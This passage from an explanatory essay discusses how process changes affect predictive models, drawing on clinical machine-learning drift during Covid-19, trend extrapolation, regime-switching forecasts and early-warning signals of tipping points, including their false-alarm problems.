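This does not prove that the model had become less accurate. More than a quarter of patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for seriously ill people. The hospital had good reason to pause the alerts in either case, because nurses with too little time cannot respond even to accurate warnings. But it would need to know which patients had sepsis before deciding whether to repair the model.

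Several mechanisms can change at once. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a hospital where the first wave brought fewer planned operations and patients in worse health. Anaesthetists there also began to record a standard rating of each patient's health more often. After the second wave, most of the change in patients had disappeared and the mix of operations had almost returned to normal, but the records were still more complete than before the pandemic.

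Whether a model got worse may also depend on the metric. The same paper describes a model that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. After the pandemic began, the model's AUROC fell, but its area under the precision–recall curve rose. The researchers attribute both changes to a shift in the outcome the model predicted. Precision normally rises when the outcome becomes more common, even if the model is no better at distinguishing patients who will be admitted from those who won't.

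Some models continued to perform well after the process changed. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a model for deciding which patients need a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. From October 2021 to September 2022, its AUROC averaged 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 in earlier tests. The patients included 328 with Covid-19, a disease absent from the model's training data. The study shows that a model can keep performing well despite a new disease and repeated changes in hospital practice, but it began well after the first wave, so it does not show how the model would have performed in the spring of 2020.

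### Forecasting the change itself

If a process drifts steadily, a forecaster can extrapolate the drift. If the lender's error rate is rising by one percentage point a month and its latest labels, which are three months old, show a rate of 13%, the lender can estimate a current rate of 16%. This estimate is right if the rise has continued over those three months. If the rise stopped three months ago, the true rate is still 13% and the estimate is three points too high.

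The productivity forecasts failed in this way. The forecasters expected the earlier trend to resume, but growth remained slow for reasons economists have not fully explained. Extending a trend can therefore be worse than repeating the latest figure.

Gradual drift may also do little harm. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients from 2017 to 2019. In a typical group of 100 patients, 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more of them than it would have in 2008 to 2010, and would wrongly flag seven more of the other 89. A method that also adapted to 1,500 unlabelled recent cases missed about as many patients with sepsis as a model simply retrained on data up to 2016.

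Forecasting drift first requires separating it from sudden shocks. A single comparison of 2016 with 2020 would mix slow changes in medical practice with the effects of the pandemic. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* therefore measures drift in a health risk score for American veterans over two separate periods, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020.

Other models allow for sudden changes by assuming that a process switches between a few states, such as boom and recession. Suppose a forecaster knows that the hospital's long-run average is either 10 or 15 and that a switch from 10 to 15 has a 5% chance each week. Starting from 10 admissions, she forecasts

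0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 12.5 = 10.125

If the switch occurs, her average error is 2.375 instead of 2.5. Knowing that a switch is possible hardly helps, because she does not know when it will come. Hendry gives the same reason for the unimpressive record of such models in economics. These models can help people recognise a switch once it has happened, but only if the model includes the new state.

### Warnings before a tipping point

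A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change moves a system into a very different state. A clear lake may absorb fertiliser for years and then quickly turn green with algae. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the threshold. Researchers call this critical slowing down and look for it in data before the system tips.

In the hospital's equation, slower recovery means that ρ rises towards 1. Each value then resembles the previous one more closely, and the values also spread out more. If the chance variation has a variance of 1, the variance of the series is

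1 / (1 − ρ²)

When a process keeps a fraction ρ of its deviation from the mean at each step and receives independent shocks of constant variance, its long-run variance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the shock variance. This ratio is 1.3 when ρ is 0.5, 2.8 when it is 0.8, and 10.3 when it is 0.95. A change in how quickly the process returns to its mean, which barely affects ordinary forecasts, can therefore be a sign of a much larger change to come.

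Experimental evidence suggests that this can work. In a 2011 study, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake until its food web changed, and observed a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the researchers expected the threshold they were pushing the lake towards, which made their task easier than monitoring a system that may not have one.

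False alarms are a serious problem. Even when ρ stays at 0.5 across two successive periods of 50 observations, the second estimate will by chance be at least 0.2 higher than the first about one time in eight. Because tipping points are rare, most alarms would be false even with a better signal. Suppose 2 of 100 lakes will tip next year, and a signal appears in 80% of the lakes that will tip and 10% of those that will not. It would appear in about 11 lakes, of which only one or two would tip.

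A past location shift can also produce the signal. If half of the observations come from before the hospital's neighbour closed and half from after, the series has a variance of about 7.6 and a correlation of about 0.9 between each value and the previous one. An analyst could conclude that the hospital was approaching a tipping point, even though its average had moved only once and the speed of return had not changed. Castle, Doornik and Hendry describe the same distortion in economic models, where an unnoticed shift pushes the estimate of ρ towards 1.

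Studying past disasters can make warning signals seem more reliable than they are. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold and selected those that had changed state by chance. These signals appeared unusually often in the selected cases, because a system that happens to drift far in one direction looks as if it is recovering slowly.

A real change can also occur without these signals. The admissions data would contain no warning of the neighbouring hospital's closure, because the cause came from outside and the speed of return was normal until that day. For the same reason, hospital records from 2019 could not have shown that a pandemic was coming.

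### A stable law of change

Each of these methods assumes that something about the change stays the same. Extending a trend assumes a constant rate of drift. A switching model assumes a fixed list of states and fixed chances of moving between them. Relying on an early-warning signal assumes that the system will lose stability gradually, as similar systems have done before. Hendry notes more generally that forecasters may be able to model the process of change, but this process can change too.

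One could add another level that models how the rate of drift varies, but that model would need its own fixed rule and would have fewer examples to learn from. A lender may have thousands of loans for estimating a default rate, a few dozen months for estimating how that rate drifts, and only two or three recessions for learning how the drift changes.

Moving up a level is still worthwhile if the higher-level rule is more stable than the lower one. The energy supplier can safely predict that freezing mornings will become more common between September and January, because the Earth's orbit causes the seasons and will be the same next year. The productivity forecasters also had a long record of steady growth, but they had no comparable reason to expect it to continue.
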